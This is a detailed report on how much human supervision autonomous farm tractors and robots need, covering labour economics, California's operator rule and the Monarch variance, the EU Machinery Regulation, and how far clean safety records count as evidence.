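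The most profitable level of supervision ranged from 13% to 85% of field time, or about 8 to 51 minutes an hour, depending on how many interventions the job needed, where the supervisor was, and how many robots were working. Even the highest figure is below the 100% that a strict rule would require, but it is much more than a farmer checking a phone now and then would provide.

Travel explains why frequent stops can make it worthwhile to stay. Suppose the supervisor is 10 minutes' drive from a robot, and each fix takes 2 minutes. Every stop then uses 22 minutes of the supervisor's time and leaves the robot standing for 12. The table compares that with staying in the field, for one hour of actual work:

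| Stops per hour of work | Supervisor's time, driving out each time | Supervisor's time, staying in the field | Time to finish, driving out | Time to finish, staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 minutes | 62 minutes | 72 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 2 | 44 minutes | 64 minutes | 84 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 3 | 66 minutes | 66 minutes | 96 minutes | 66 minutes |

At three stops an hour, staying takes no more of the supervisor's time than leaving, and the work finishes half an hour sooner. When rain is on the way, the machine time saved could justify staying at two stops an hour, or even one. With two robots in the same field, staying and leaving take the supervisor equal time at about half as many stops per robot. The best way to reduce supervision is therefore to make the robot stop less often, and Maritan and colleagues also name reliability as a priority for manufacturers.

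Ørum and colleagues used a different calculation and found a similar sensitivity on the Dutch farm. They added a 3-metre-wide robot to a farm that already had a tractor, and assumed that a person could supervise only one robot at a time because supervising a fleet was not yet practical in the area.

| Supervision per hour of robot work | Labour on the farm per year | Compared with tractor only (657 hours) |
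|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 516 hours | 21% less |
| 15 minutes | 611 hours | 7% less |
| 30 minutes | 669 hours | 2% more |

When each hour of robot work took 30 minutes of a person's time, the robot saved no labour, partly because it is narrow and slow and so needs more hours to cover the same land. When Ørum and colleagues assumed one person could monitor four robots, robots became the best choice for almost all of the jobs they considered, and with five, for all of them. Even so, the robot was worth less to the farm than its estimated price of €150,000 in every scenario they tabulated.

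### What changes with large American machines

British and Dutch studies of small robots may not apply to a farm with wide implements and square fields. In *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines*, Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025) adapted the Hands Free Hectare programme to a 2,610-hectare maize and soybean farm in Indiana. They ran 72,026 combinations of wages, equipment costs, subscription fees, working hours and other conditions, in which human intervention took 6 to 54 minutes of each machine hour.

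The table shows how autonomy changed the farm's yearly return per hectare in a best case and in the case the researchers consider likely in the short term. Both cases assume only 6 minutes of intervention an hour.

| Situation | Best case | Likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Hired labour available at $30 an hour | $7.70 less | $63.41 less |
| The same, with no subscription fee | $15.02 more | $4.68 more |
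| No hired labour at any wage | $1,616 more | $1,550 more |

A farm that can hire drivers is therefore better off doing so, unless the manufacturer drops its fee. In the best case, labour would have to cost more than $44 an hour before autonomy paid off. The figure in the last row is so large because, without drivers or autonomy, the farm could work only 1,084 of its 2,610 hectares while still paying for all its machinery.

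Low supervision is necessary for a profit on such a farm, but it isn't enough. In every scenario that came close to profitability, a person intervened for 6 minutes an hour, the lowest level tested. But hired labour had already fallen from 1,536 hours a year to 131 in the likely case, so there was little labour left to save. The fee and the machines' lower efficiency mattered more.

Autonomy looked better for farms that could expand. In the likely case, the farm could grow to 3,528 hectares and earn about $107,000 a year more than a conventional farm that had also expanded. When Strine and colleagues included the cost of extra wear on the machinery, that gain became a loss of about $85,000. A farmer therefore can't count on expansion to pay for the equipment without knowing the resale value of a heavily used autonomous tractor.

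### Stops, accidents and the supervisor's other work

Most of these studies assume the share of time spent on supervision rather than deriving it from measured stops. Six minutes an hour could mean a six-minute remote fix every hour or a 30-minute visit every five hours. The labour cost is the same, but hourly fixes interrupt the supervisor five times as often, while the visits keep the machine stopped for longer each time. Maritan and colleagues model the farmer's problem more closely by varying the number of interventions.

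Strine and colleagues also vary intervention time and field efficiency separately. On a real farm the two are linked, because a stop uses the supervisor's time and delays the machine. The study's combination of long interventions and perfect efficiency is therefore unlikely, and a farm using the results should change both figures together.

Accidents are a more serious omission. Strine and colleagues do not include them among the seven conditions they vary, and Ørum and colleagues count only fuel, labour and machinery. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues calculate the cost of a supervision rule but not of the injuries it might prevent, so their results can show that constant supervision is expensive but not that it is a bad rule.

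As a rough calculation, suppose a machine works 1,000 hours a year and constant supervision adds 54 minutes of labour to each hour. At $30 an hour, the extra labour costs $27,000 a year. If a serious accident costs $2.7 million, the extra supervision pays for itself if it prevents at least one such accident per 100,000 machine hours. Nobody yet has enough records to know whether it would. Even a supervisor who reacts too slowly to prevent a collision could keep a walker from entering the field.

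The studies also differ over what the supervisor can do between stops. In the 50% case, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues assume the supervisor stays in the field but spends half the time on other work, such as selling grain or using a computer in a parked vehicle, which seems realistic. In the 10% case, the programme counts the other 54 minutes of each hour as free for any job, but someone who may have to answer an alert at any moment can do paperwork and shouldn't be driving a combine or mixing chemicals.

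The assumption is hardest to defend for night work. Strine and colleagues have the machines work 18 hours a day in the likely case and 21 in the best, and suggest that one farmer could run all 2,610 hectares without hired help. The farm has two tractors, a combine and a sprayer. If all four worked at once and each needed a 6-minute fix every hour, the farmer would get an alert about every 15 minutes, including at night.

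Ørum and colleagues are more cautious. They limit supervision to 40 hours a week in their basic case and warn that labour outside normal hours may cost more. A farm that wants to run its machines all night should budget for a second supervisor or a remote service, even if the machines need only a few minutes of help an hour.

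## Checking what the law requires of the operator or supervisor

The law may require an operator on each tractor, even if one person could supervise three of them from the farm office. California's workplace safety code contains such a rule. Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, found no federal equivalent.

California's rule is workplace law, which binds the employer, while the European Union's new machinery rules are product law and bind mainly the manufacturer. A farm can therefore break the law by using a machine that is legal to sell. Britain and Australia also have voluntary codes of practice.

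### California's rule and its narrow exception

Section 3441(b) requires all self-propelled farm equipment that is moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls." The operator may ride somewhere other than the driving seat if controls for starting, accelerating, slowing and stopping are within reach. Berg traces the rule to about 1960. The present wording dates from 1977, and a 1985 review left it unchanged.

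An operator may be off the machine only if it is furrow-guided, meaning that its wheels follow the furrows between crop rows. Even then, four conditions apply:

- The operator has a good view of the machine's path and of any employees nearby.
- The brake, the throttle and any steering controls are within easy reach.
- The operator is no more than 10 feet (3 metres) from the controls and doesn't have to climb over anything to use them.
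- The machine travels at no more than 2 miles an hour (3.2 km/h).

Short accounts of the rule sometimes omit the requirement that the machine be furrow-guided. A tractor that steers by satellite is not, so slowing it to 2 miles an hour and walking beside it would not make it legal. Pottinger's planter would meet none of the conditions, since it runs at 2.8 miles an hour with its supervisor at home or in a meeting.

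Cal/OSHA, the state agency that enforces the rule, considers it unambiguous, but the Standards Board, the state body that writes the rules, has disagreed. *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022), written by an engineer at the board, points out that the controls of a driverless tractor may not be on the tractor. The code does not specify whether someone with a laptop is "stationed" at those controls. However, the next sentence of the rule describes alternative positions "on the vehicle", which favours Cal/OSHA's reading, and the board later adopted that reading.

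### The first petition, and why it failed

Anyone can petition the Standards Board to change a rule. In November 2018, AEM, the equipment makers' association, petitioned it to allow autonomous machines to work with nobody aboard as long as the farm followed the manufacturer's instructions.

According to Berg (2019), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*, Cal/OSHA asked AEM for a copy of such instructions, a list of places where the machines were used commercially, and any injury data. AEM supplied none of it, explaining that the data did not exist and that no working machine yet met the ISO standard of the time.

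Cal/OSHA also consulted Stavros Vougioukas, who studies farm robots at the University of California, Davis. He was not sure existing sensors would prevent an injury if a worker fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. At the time, he thought a person should ride on the machine.

The board denied the petition in May 2019. Berg had advised the manufacturers to come back with data that "conclusively demonstrates" safety. Nobody could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because an accident remains possible after any number of safe hours.

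### Monarch's trial in two vineyards

The Californian company Monarch Tractor instead asked Cal/OSHA for an *experimental variance*, temporary permission to depart from a rule to test something. Its 40-horsepower electric tractor can run with or without a driver. After 19 months of talks, Cal/OSHA approved a trial in August 2021 with three tractors at two vineyards, Wente in Livermore and Crocker & Starr in St Helena.

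The trial had three phases:

| Phase | Where the person had to be | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| One: 500 hours or one year, whichever came later | On the tractor | No close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents |
| Two: another 500 hours, with all four seasons covered by the end | On site, with live video and a remote stop | The same |
| Three | On site, watching the video | None; a safety report every six months |

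Phase 1 corresponds to stage 2 in the move out of the cab, and the other two phases are closest to stage 3. The variance never allowed a supervisor to be off the farm.

In phase two, the supervisor had to look at the video after every alert and at least twice an hour, much more often than the four-hourly checks Sabanto recommends. After an emergency stop, the supervisor also had to speak to someone standing with the tractor before it could move again. That is safer than relying on a front camera, but it means someone has to be at the tractor after every such stop.

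The tractor could travel at no more than 5 km/h. It had to give a warning when it detected someone in its path 5 to 10 metres away, start braking at 2 to 5 metres, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres). With a half-second delay and the moderate braking assumed earlier, a tractor at that speed stops in about 1.2 metres, so it could meet these limits comfortably.

If the tractor failed to brake, the variance required the supervisor to stop it remotely before it reached the 7-foot limit. A tractor 5 metres from a person standing still reaches them in 3.6 seconds, so the supervisor would have to start braking within 1.7 seconds to stop it 7 feet away. The earlier delay budget allowed five seconds. The alert at 10 metres helps, because the supervisor may already be looking at the screen, but only the machine can reliably brake in time.

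People in the field also had to wear high-visibility vests and take training, and they could not wear headphones, lie down or sleep there while the tractor was working. The ban on lying down and sleeping reduces one of the hardest detection problems, spotting a person on the ground, but a worker could still collapse. Signs at every corner and entrance had to give the contact details of someone who could stop the tractor quickly. The supervisor needed training in first aid and in freeing a person pinned under the machine.

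Monarch moved to phase two in January 2022. When Cal/OSHA staff visited a month later, they found that the workers had left the field for the test. Berg pointed out that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to learn whether the tractor avoids people.

### The second petition and the 4–3 vote

Monarch petitioned for a permanent change in December 2021, while its trial was still running. Under its proposal, any manufacturer could certify its own technology after 500 hours with someone aboard and 500 without, provided there had been no close calls. The supervisor would still have been on site during the second 500 hours.

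The company reported 590 hours of autonomous work, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. By the hearing on 16 June 2022, the totals had reached 1,300 hours and 131,758 detections. The detection counts leave out anyone the tractor failed to detect, and they don't show how many of the people detected were field workers at work.

The transcript of the hearing, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Public Meeting and Business Meeting* (2022), gives both sides' arguments in detail. The industry's case was mainly about the driver. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called autonomy "the ultimate engineering control", because someone who is no longer on the tractor cannot roll over with it or breathe in what it sprays. Monarch's Praveen Penmetsa said that growers wanted to keep their drivers but have them watch the tractor instead of riding it.

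AEM also cited more than 900 autonomous mining trucks that had covered 90 million miles without a lost-time injury caused by the system. It conceded that it had no extensive data on farm machines. The trucks' record is useful evidence that large driverless vehicles can work safely near people, but a mine can control who enters and train everyone who does, which is harder in a vineyard at harvest.

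The farmworker organisations were more concerned about everyone else in the field. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation gave the example of a worker who falls in the tractor's path when a sensor has failed or poor maintenance has weakened the brakes. She argued that a driverless tractor alone in a Midwestern wheat field is very different from one among people picking grapes, and that growers could already use electric tractors and precision weeders with a driver in the seat. She also wanted the state to notify worker advocates before granting a variance, because most farmworkers have no union that would hear about it.

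Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation praised the sensors but wanted to keep the driver as well. He argued that technology fails and people get tired, so each should back up the other. In his view, no amount of committee discussion would change that.

Little and Katten were largely talking about different people. Removing the driver eliminates the driver's risk of a rollover, but pickers could still be run over, and that risk may increase. Steiger addresses both risks but assumes that the driver would be an effective backup. Bashiri's simulator results suggest that someone who has sat idle on a tractor for weeks may react slowly. That person could still hear a shout, but would be exposed to rollovers and spray. Which risk is greater depends on the job. Spraying an empty vineyard favours removing the driver, while hauling bins through a picking crew favours keeping one.

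Several board members doubted the clean record. Neither vineyard had union representation, and David Harrison argued that workers there were the least likely to report a hazard. If a worker jumped out of the way and didn't report it, the record would still show no close calls. Harrison also mistakenly referred to 1,300 workers instead of 1,300 hours, but his argument doesn't depend on the figure. The variance allowed Cal/OSHA to make unannounced visits and interview workers in private, which would have been a way to check for unreported incidents.

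The board voted 4–3 to deny the petition. Barbara Burgel, Harrison, Laura Stock and the chair, Dave Thomas, voted for denial. Kathleen Crawford, Nola Kennedy and Chris Laszcz-Davis voted against it. Laszcz-Davis wanted a committee immediately, so that the people affected could help decide which data to collect instead of arguing about it afterwards. Kernazitskas had also recommended a committee, whose eight topics would include supervision and restarting.

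The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision*, which the board voted to adopt, called rulemaking premature until the variance was complete. Monarch's Jake Winters had already explained to the board that this meant a long wait, because the variance would end only when the board ruled on a permanent variance for the same vineyards, when a new rule took effect, or after five years. The board was putting off a new rule until the variance ended, and a permanent variance would help only two farms, which left the five-year limit of 6 August 2026.

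By then there was little left to wait for. Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### What changed in August 2024

Cal/OSHA softened its position in a memo to the board in August 2024. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* describes the agency as officially dropping its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles. In practice, though, a farm could use a driverless machine only if no workers were in the zone of danger, which Agri-Pulse summarises as limiting robots to empty fields.

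Even this may not have been new. ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation* reported at the time of the first petition that Cal/OSHA applied the rule only when workers were in the field with the machine. Yet in 2022 Berg wrote that any employer running a self-driving tractor with neither an operator at the controls nor a variance was in violation, and he made no exception for empty fields. A farm that followed the agency's statements over those years could reasonably have been confused.

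Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, told The Mendocino Voice that Cal/OSHA has no authority over a field with no employees in it because the field is not a "place of employment". The Mendocino Voice added that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this. The local example is a vineyard near Hopland where six robots treat the vines with ultraviolet light after dark. The robots have no riders, but a person in the field controls them.

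If any employee in the field brings the rule back into force, a supervisor at the field edge might make the machine illegal to run, while one ten miles away who isn't watching it would not. The memo's narrower wording about a zone of danger avoids this awkward result, since someone behind a fence or well outside the machine's reach is not in danger from it. A farm should ask Cal/OSHA in writing how far away its supervisor has to be.

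Visits to the machine are easier to reconcile with the rule because it applies to equipment in motion. An employee can refill a sprayer that is standing still, but the sprayer must not start again until that person has left. This is another reason for the block on remote restarts described earlier.

The empty-field reading suits tillage, mowing and night spraying, but it does not help much when a lettuce crew walks beside the tractor all day. Little told Rice Farming that the memo had given farmers some clarity, but that many kinds of farm work need people around.

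For fields with people in them, Cal/OSHA suggested starting with machines under 500 pounds, with 20 horsepower and a top speed of 2 miles an hour. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* said these conditions would probably be impossible to meet. The Hopland robots weigh about 900 pounds each, and Monarch's tractor had twice the suggested power. Speed is the most useful of the three limits, because the example machine stops in about 65 centimetres at 2 miles an hour, whereas a light robot that fails to stop can still injure someone, particularly if it carries a blade.

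### The committee of 2025 and the position in late 2026

In November 2024 the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board finally ordered its staff to convene a committee. The committee's goals included planning how to collect data, according to the board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Its 26 members came from farming, manufacturing, labour, universities and state agencies. They met in March, May and August 2025, and watched a demonstration at the August meeting in Salinas.

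In June, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) reported little consensus on the committee. In August, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) quoted Tim Bucher, whose company Agtonomy fits tractors with autonomy systems, arguing that software as capable as a human driver should itself count as the operator. This would satisfy the rule by redefining "operator", but it would leave open the question the committee had met to discuss, which was how to show that the software is that capable.

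After the meetings, the staff set out four options, which Agri-Pulse describes:

1. Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, as California does for self-driving cars.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rule for now.

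Farm groups disliked the first three options. Little questioned whether Cal/OSHA had the staff to approve every machine and pointed out that similar equipment already runs without a rider in parks and along roadsides, where the farm rule doesn't apply. The investor Connie Bowen said that start-ups raising money for 18 months at a time could not wait a year or more for a permit. Several companies preferred the fourth option together with better use of existing tools, but the main tool is the variance, and only Monarch had been through the variance process. Agtonomy applied for a variance in January 2025.

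Labour representatives asked for more information about accidents and near misses. The staff had found almost none, in California or abroad, partly because accident records don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. The board can therefore conclude very little from the absence of recorded injuries. Adding a box for autonomous operation to the accident form would cost almost nothing and would help whichever option the board chose.

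On 31 August 2026, The Mendocino Voice reported that the board had given no notice of rulemaking and had not put autonomous equipment on any agenda that year. The staff had drafted regulatory options but had not made them public. The 1977 wording was still in force. Anyone planning to run a driverless machine in California should check the board's agendas from September 2026 onward before relying on this.

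### Does the rule prevent the evidence needed to change it?

Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers called the situation an impasse. He told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law." The newspaper asked two worker foundations about this, and neither replied.

He is right about one kind of data. A Californian farm needs a variance to run tractors with nobody aboard among its employees, so without one it can't collect data on how that works. In 2022 Vougioukas, who by then favoured allowing more machines into the field, made a related argument to the board. He said that some dangerous situations are impossible to predict and will appear only after many machines have worked for a long time in varied conditions.

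But most of the missing evidence is available by other means:

| Source | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous work with an operator aboard, among Californian workers | People whom the machine detects late or not at all; how often the operator has to brake | How people behave around an empty seat; how well a remote supervisor copes |
| Driverless work in empty Californian fields | False stops, boundary errors and lost links in local dust and heat | Whether the machine stops for workers |
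| Commercial use in other states | Rare faults over many more hours | Crowded fields, unless the records show who was nearby |
| Experimental variances | Driverless work among Californian workers | Rare faults, because the trials are small |
| Dummies and simulation | Cases too dangerous to stage with people | Behaviour that nobody thought to include |

The first row matters most because it is already legal. Monarch collected its first 500 hours with an operator aboard between June 2020 and August 2021, before Cal/OSHA approved the variance. A similar trial could record video whenever anyone comes within 10 metres, and independent reviewers could count the people the machine failed to detect. The operator would sometimes brake before the machine did, so the log should also show whether the software had already issued a stop command. Unions could help choose the farms and the reviewers, which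 would address the board's complaint about workers who are afraid to speak.

Data from other states is plentiful but harder to use. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports an industry total of 350,000 hours of safe use, and Sabanto's Evan Pope said the company had repeatedly offered Cal/OSHA its records from Illinois, Iowa, Florida and Texas. If people were near the machines for 1% of the industry total, only 3,500 hours would be relevant to safety around people. Nobody has published the real share. The full 350,000 hours are still good evidence about steering, boundaries and stopping for fixed obstacles, and Cal/OSHA would lose nothing by examining the data.

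John Shutske, the farm-safety specialist quoted earlier on design standards, addressed this at the committee's first meeting. According to Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture*, he distinguished between how long a machine has gone without an incident and how it avoided one. He wanted manufacturers to record what the machine encountered and how it responded. When Miiller asked about using trials from outside California, Shutske replied that the main issue was whether people trust the data. One regulator warned that state agencies could not process so much data before the technology had advanced.

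The variance was supposed to fill the remaining gap. The trial was legal, but it lost much of its value when the workers left the field. The state also relied on one small company with three tractors for its evidence. A better test would have used several variances at once, on farms with and without unions, with a common form for reporting close calls. It would also have survived one company's collapse. The impasse is therefore partly legal, but mostly due to slow approvals and poorly designed trials.

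### What a supervisor is in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. It defines such machinery as having a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. The 2006 directive that the regulation replaces has no supervisor role.

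The *supervisory function* is the equipment that lets the supervisor do this from a distance. The regulation describes it as remote, non-permanent surveillance, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets out what the manufacturer has to provide, where the function is relevant to the machine:

- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of how the machine is working, moving and positioned in its travel and working area.
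- The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or approaching, that need a response.
- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These commands work only when the supervisor can see the movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operating.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

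A camera view counts as seeing indirectly. Sabanto's override requires live video from only the front camera, which would be hard to reconcile with the fourth point because the working area includes the ground beside and behind the implement. Pottinger comes closer to complying because he looks at the front, rear and side before approving a crossing. Restarting at night with a camera image too dark to show the working area would not comply, even if the supervisor felt confident.

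The third point raises a problem for farm work in particular, because some remote adjustments do not stop the machine, start it or move it to safety. Pottinger, for example, changes seed rate and depth remotely. A manufacturer might argue that these settings belong to a separate control system for the implement. The regulation doesn't settle this, so a buyer should ask which remote adjustments the manufacturer's risk assessment covers.

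Losing the radio link is another difficulty. Under Annex III, an interrupted connection must not create a dangerous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly when the connection returns, and an outage must not prevent it from stopping once someone has given the command. The earlier plan for a lost link let a planter continue for several minutes if it could still detect people by itself. Under a strict reading of the last point in the list, the planter has to stop when the link drops because the supervisory function is no longer active. Under a looser reading, the function remains active during a short gap. Until a standard or court ruling settles the question, the manufacturer's instructions should state how long the planter may continue without the link, and why.

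The regulation also requires the machine to work inside a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both. Because fencing is expensive, most field machines will need to rely on detection. The machine's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders.

### The gap for type-approved tractors

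The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors, the most common farm machines, if they fall under Regulation 167/2013, the EU's type-approval law for farm vehicles. It does cover machinery mounted on those tractors. Under type approval, an authority checks a vehicle type against common technical requirements before the manufacturer may sell it.

The type-approval law was written for vehicles with a driver. It sets requirements for the seat, the controls and the view from the cab, but as adopted in 2013 it does not provide for a supervisor or a supervisory function. A self-propelled sprayer with an autonomous mode therefore has to meet section 3.2.4 from January 2027, while an approved tractor pulling a trailed sprayer may not have to.

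To count as a tractor in law, a machine must have a design speed of at least 6 km/h. A slower field robot comes under the Machinery Regulation instead, so the rules on supervision can be more detailed for a small robot than for a 15-tonne tractor. A faster machine without a cab is a harder case because it may count as a tractor but have no seat to test.

The maker of a kit that converts an existing tractor could treat the kit as machinery mounted on the tractor, as part of the tractor, or as a modification that requires a new approval. A different party is responsible for the autonomous mode in each case, so a farm should ask the seller for a written statement of which law covers that mode and who declares that it complies. The employer's duties under workplace law apply in all three cases. Because the EU can amend both laws, the farm should check the consolidated version in force on the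 day of delivery.

### Guidelines and codes in Japan, Britain and Australia

Japan's agriculture ministry first issued safety guidelines for robotic farm machines in 2017. They covered machines that work with nobody aboard while a person watches from the field or its edge. The ministry has since turned to remote monitoring. Under the guidelines, the manufacturer assesses the risks and reduces them by design, while the user keeps outsiders away from the working area and stops the machine if someone enters.

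Britain has a voluntary code of practice, BS 8646, for using autonomous machines in farming and horticulture. General safety law is binding, and it requires employers to assess the risks to employees and anyone else the work might affect. In England and Wales this often includes walkers, because public footpaths cross many fields and a farmer can't simply close one while the tractor is working. A farm that can't keep walkers out has to slow the machine, reroute it or put a person beside the path.

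Australia's code, from Grain Producers Australia, is also voluntary and is subordinate to a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors AC May 2025 list of documents* (2025) includes a Grain Producers Australia document among the papers of California's advisory committee. The code is written for broadacre grain farms, where a field may be empty of people for days, so its approach would transfer more easily to a Californian rice field than to a strawberry farm with forty pickers.

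A general duty gives a farm more freedom than California's rule but also leaves it with more to prove. After an accident in California, an inspector can ask whether anyone was at the controls. In Britain or Australia, the farm has to show why it thought its arrangement was safe enough, and the obvious evidence is a written risk assessment that states the supervisor's position, duties and response time.

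| Rules | Where the supervisor may be | What must be visible | Who must be kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3441(b) | On the machine; within 10 feet of the controls if it is furrow-guided and no faster than 2 mph | For the furrow exception, the machine's path and employees nearby | Nobody, because an operator is at the controls |
| California, Cal/OSHA's 2024 reading | Outside the zone of danger | Not specified | All workers, from the zone of danger |
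| California, Monarch's variance, phases two and three | On site | Live video from the tractor | Nobody from the field, but the tractor had to stop before anyone came within 7 feet |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 (not type-approved tractors) | Anywhere, if the supervisory function is active | The movement and working area, directly or by camera, for any remote command | Everyone, if the machine relies on an enclosed zone; otherwise it must detect people |
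| Japan's guidelines, as first issued | In the field or at its edge | The machine and its surroundings | People not involved in the work |
| Britain and Australia, general safety duties supported by voluntary codes | Wherever the farm's risk assessment can justify | Whatever the supervisor's duties require | Anyone the farm can't otherwise protect |

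## Deciding when the human may step back, and when to return

Laws that allow a tractor to work without a driver rarely specify when a particular farm's tractor is ready to do so. The farm has to decide, often in a busy season, when two good weeks can make the decision look easier than it is. It needs a *gate*, a set of conditions fixed in advance that it must meet before the human role moves to the next stage.

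### Five gates

In 2020, Baillie and colleagues found too little information on expected performance, test methods and pass marks for autonomous machines in the field. ARRNet's procedure now fills part of this gap by testing whether a robot detects an obstacle, but it doesn't test whether a farm can do without a person overseeing it. In the table, conditions in italics are based at least partly on a standard or law, and the others are based on judgement.

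| Move | Stopping | Work quality | Information | Person's response | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 to 1 | Driver can override the steering at once | Neighbouring passes line up | Receiver warns of poor accuracy | Driver has practised taking over | Map shows boundaries and fixed obstacles |
| Stage 1 to 2 | *Machine stops by itself for obstacles and at the boundary* | Machine holds the settings the operator chose | Log records every stop and its cause | Operator brakes if the machine is late, and notes it | Nobody else is in the field |
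| Stage 2 to 3 | *Machine detects at least 95% of test obstacles and responds within half a second* | Machine detects faults that the farm stages | *Machine responds safely when it loses a sensor or signal* | Supervisor has practised judging stops | *Law allows an empty cab*; someone checks the field before each start |
| Stage 3 to 4 | Machine passes the same tests in all approved light and weather | Farm can afford the area a hidden fault could spoil between checks | *Supervisor gets alerts and can see the working area*; a silent link raises an alarm | Someone answers alerts and can reach the machine at all working hours | Farm has approved each field separately |
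| Stage 4 to 5 | Machines also stop for each other | As for stage 4, on every machine | Display shows which machine needs help first | Stops take up no more than about half the supervisor's time | Machines are close enough for visits |

The stopping conditions follow from ISO 18497, and the half-second and 95% figures come from ARRNet's voluntary procedure for small and medium robots. The requirements for the supervisor's alerts and view come from the EU Machinery Regulation, so they don't bind the maker of a type-approved tractor, but a farm can still insist on them. Neither the ISO standard nor the regulation sets a number of trouble-free hours after which the supervisor may leave the field.

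To pass a gate, a farm has to meet every condition, because accurate steering can't make up for a blind spot beside the implement. Passing the gate covers only one task, with one implement, in one operating domain.

Baillie and colleagues recommend testing every state a tractor needs for its work. They list twelve basic behaviours, including waiting, checking itself, starting up and shutting down. A tractor can spend 100 hours driving up and down a field and start up only ten times, yet someone is most likely to be standing next to it when it starts.

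### How little a clean record proves

A dangerous failure here means any event in which the machine fails to stop for a person or leaves its field, whether or not anyone is hurt. Suppose such failures happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

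e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a machine has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, a manufacturer needs 30,000 hours of operation without one. That would take 60 years with one machine working 500 hours a year, or one year with a hundred machines working 300 hours each.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 150 (one season on a farm) | One in 50 hours |
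| 500 (the minimum for the first phase of Monarch's variance) | One in 167 hours |
| 3,000 | One in 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | One in 10,000 hours |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A tractor that has run 150 hours without a failure may be very safe, but that record is too short to distinguish it from one that fails every 50 hours. After one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the manufacturer needs more than 47,000 hours to support the same claim.

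Makers of driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to go that far.

Farms can pool their hours if their machines have the same hardware and software and do the same work in similar conditions. Precision Farming Dealer reports that 200 to 300 Sabanto systems are in use. If 250 of them each ran 300 hours in a year without a dangerous failure, the upper limit on the rate of such failures would be one in 25,000 hours. But Miller describes Sabanto tractors tilling and seeding as well as mowing tens of thousands of acres of sod, and hours spent mowing short grass are poor evidence that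 a tractor will detect someone beside a planter at night.

### What staged tests, simulation and near misses can add

Clean hours accumulate slowly as evidence because people are seldom in the way. A staged test with a dummy measures detection directly, and the farm can then estimate how often it matters:

dangerous failures per hour = times per hour that someone is in the way × share of people the machine misses

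If someone gets in the way once in 300 hours, a machine that misses 5% of people fails dangerously once in 6,000 hours, and one that misses 1% does so once in 30,000 hours.

The 3 ÷ n rule also works for a large number of trials. After 300 dummy trials without a miss, the upper limit on the share missed is about 1%. An exact calculation shows that 59 trials without a miss are needed for a limit of 5%. With ARRNet's minimum of five repeats, the limit is 45% even if there are no misses. A farm could run 59 trials in a few days, whereas showing a rate of one failure in 6,000 hours from clean hours alone would take 18,000 hours.

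These limits apply only to the positions and light that the farm tested. Spreading the trials over different positions helps but leaves fewer for each. With four positions and about 15 trials in each, the limit for any single position is 18%. The farm should run a full set of trials for any position or kind of light that worries it, or leave that condition out of the operating domain. The trials also don't cover behaviour that a dummy can't reproduce, such as climbing onto the drawbar of a moving implement or chasing a dog into the tractor's path.

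Simulation can cover more varied conditions than field testing, because a manufacturer can change the light, the slope and a person's clothing thousands of times overnight. It can also replay every recorded stop for a person through a new version of the software to check that the machine would still have stopped. But if the simulated dust is thinner than real dust, all the simulated hours share that error, so they should not be added to field hours in the 3 ÷ n calculation. A buyer can ask whether the simulator correctly predicted the results of field tests that its designers had not used to adjust it.

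Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. A farm might define one as a moving machine coming within 3 metres of a person before it starts to brake. Four near misses in 300 hours would be ample reason to act, but having none would offer little reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 hours.

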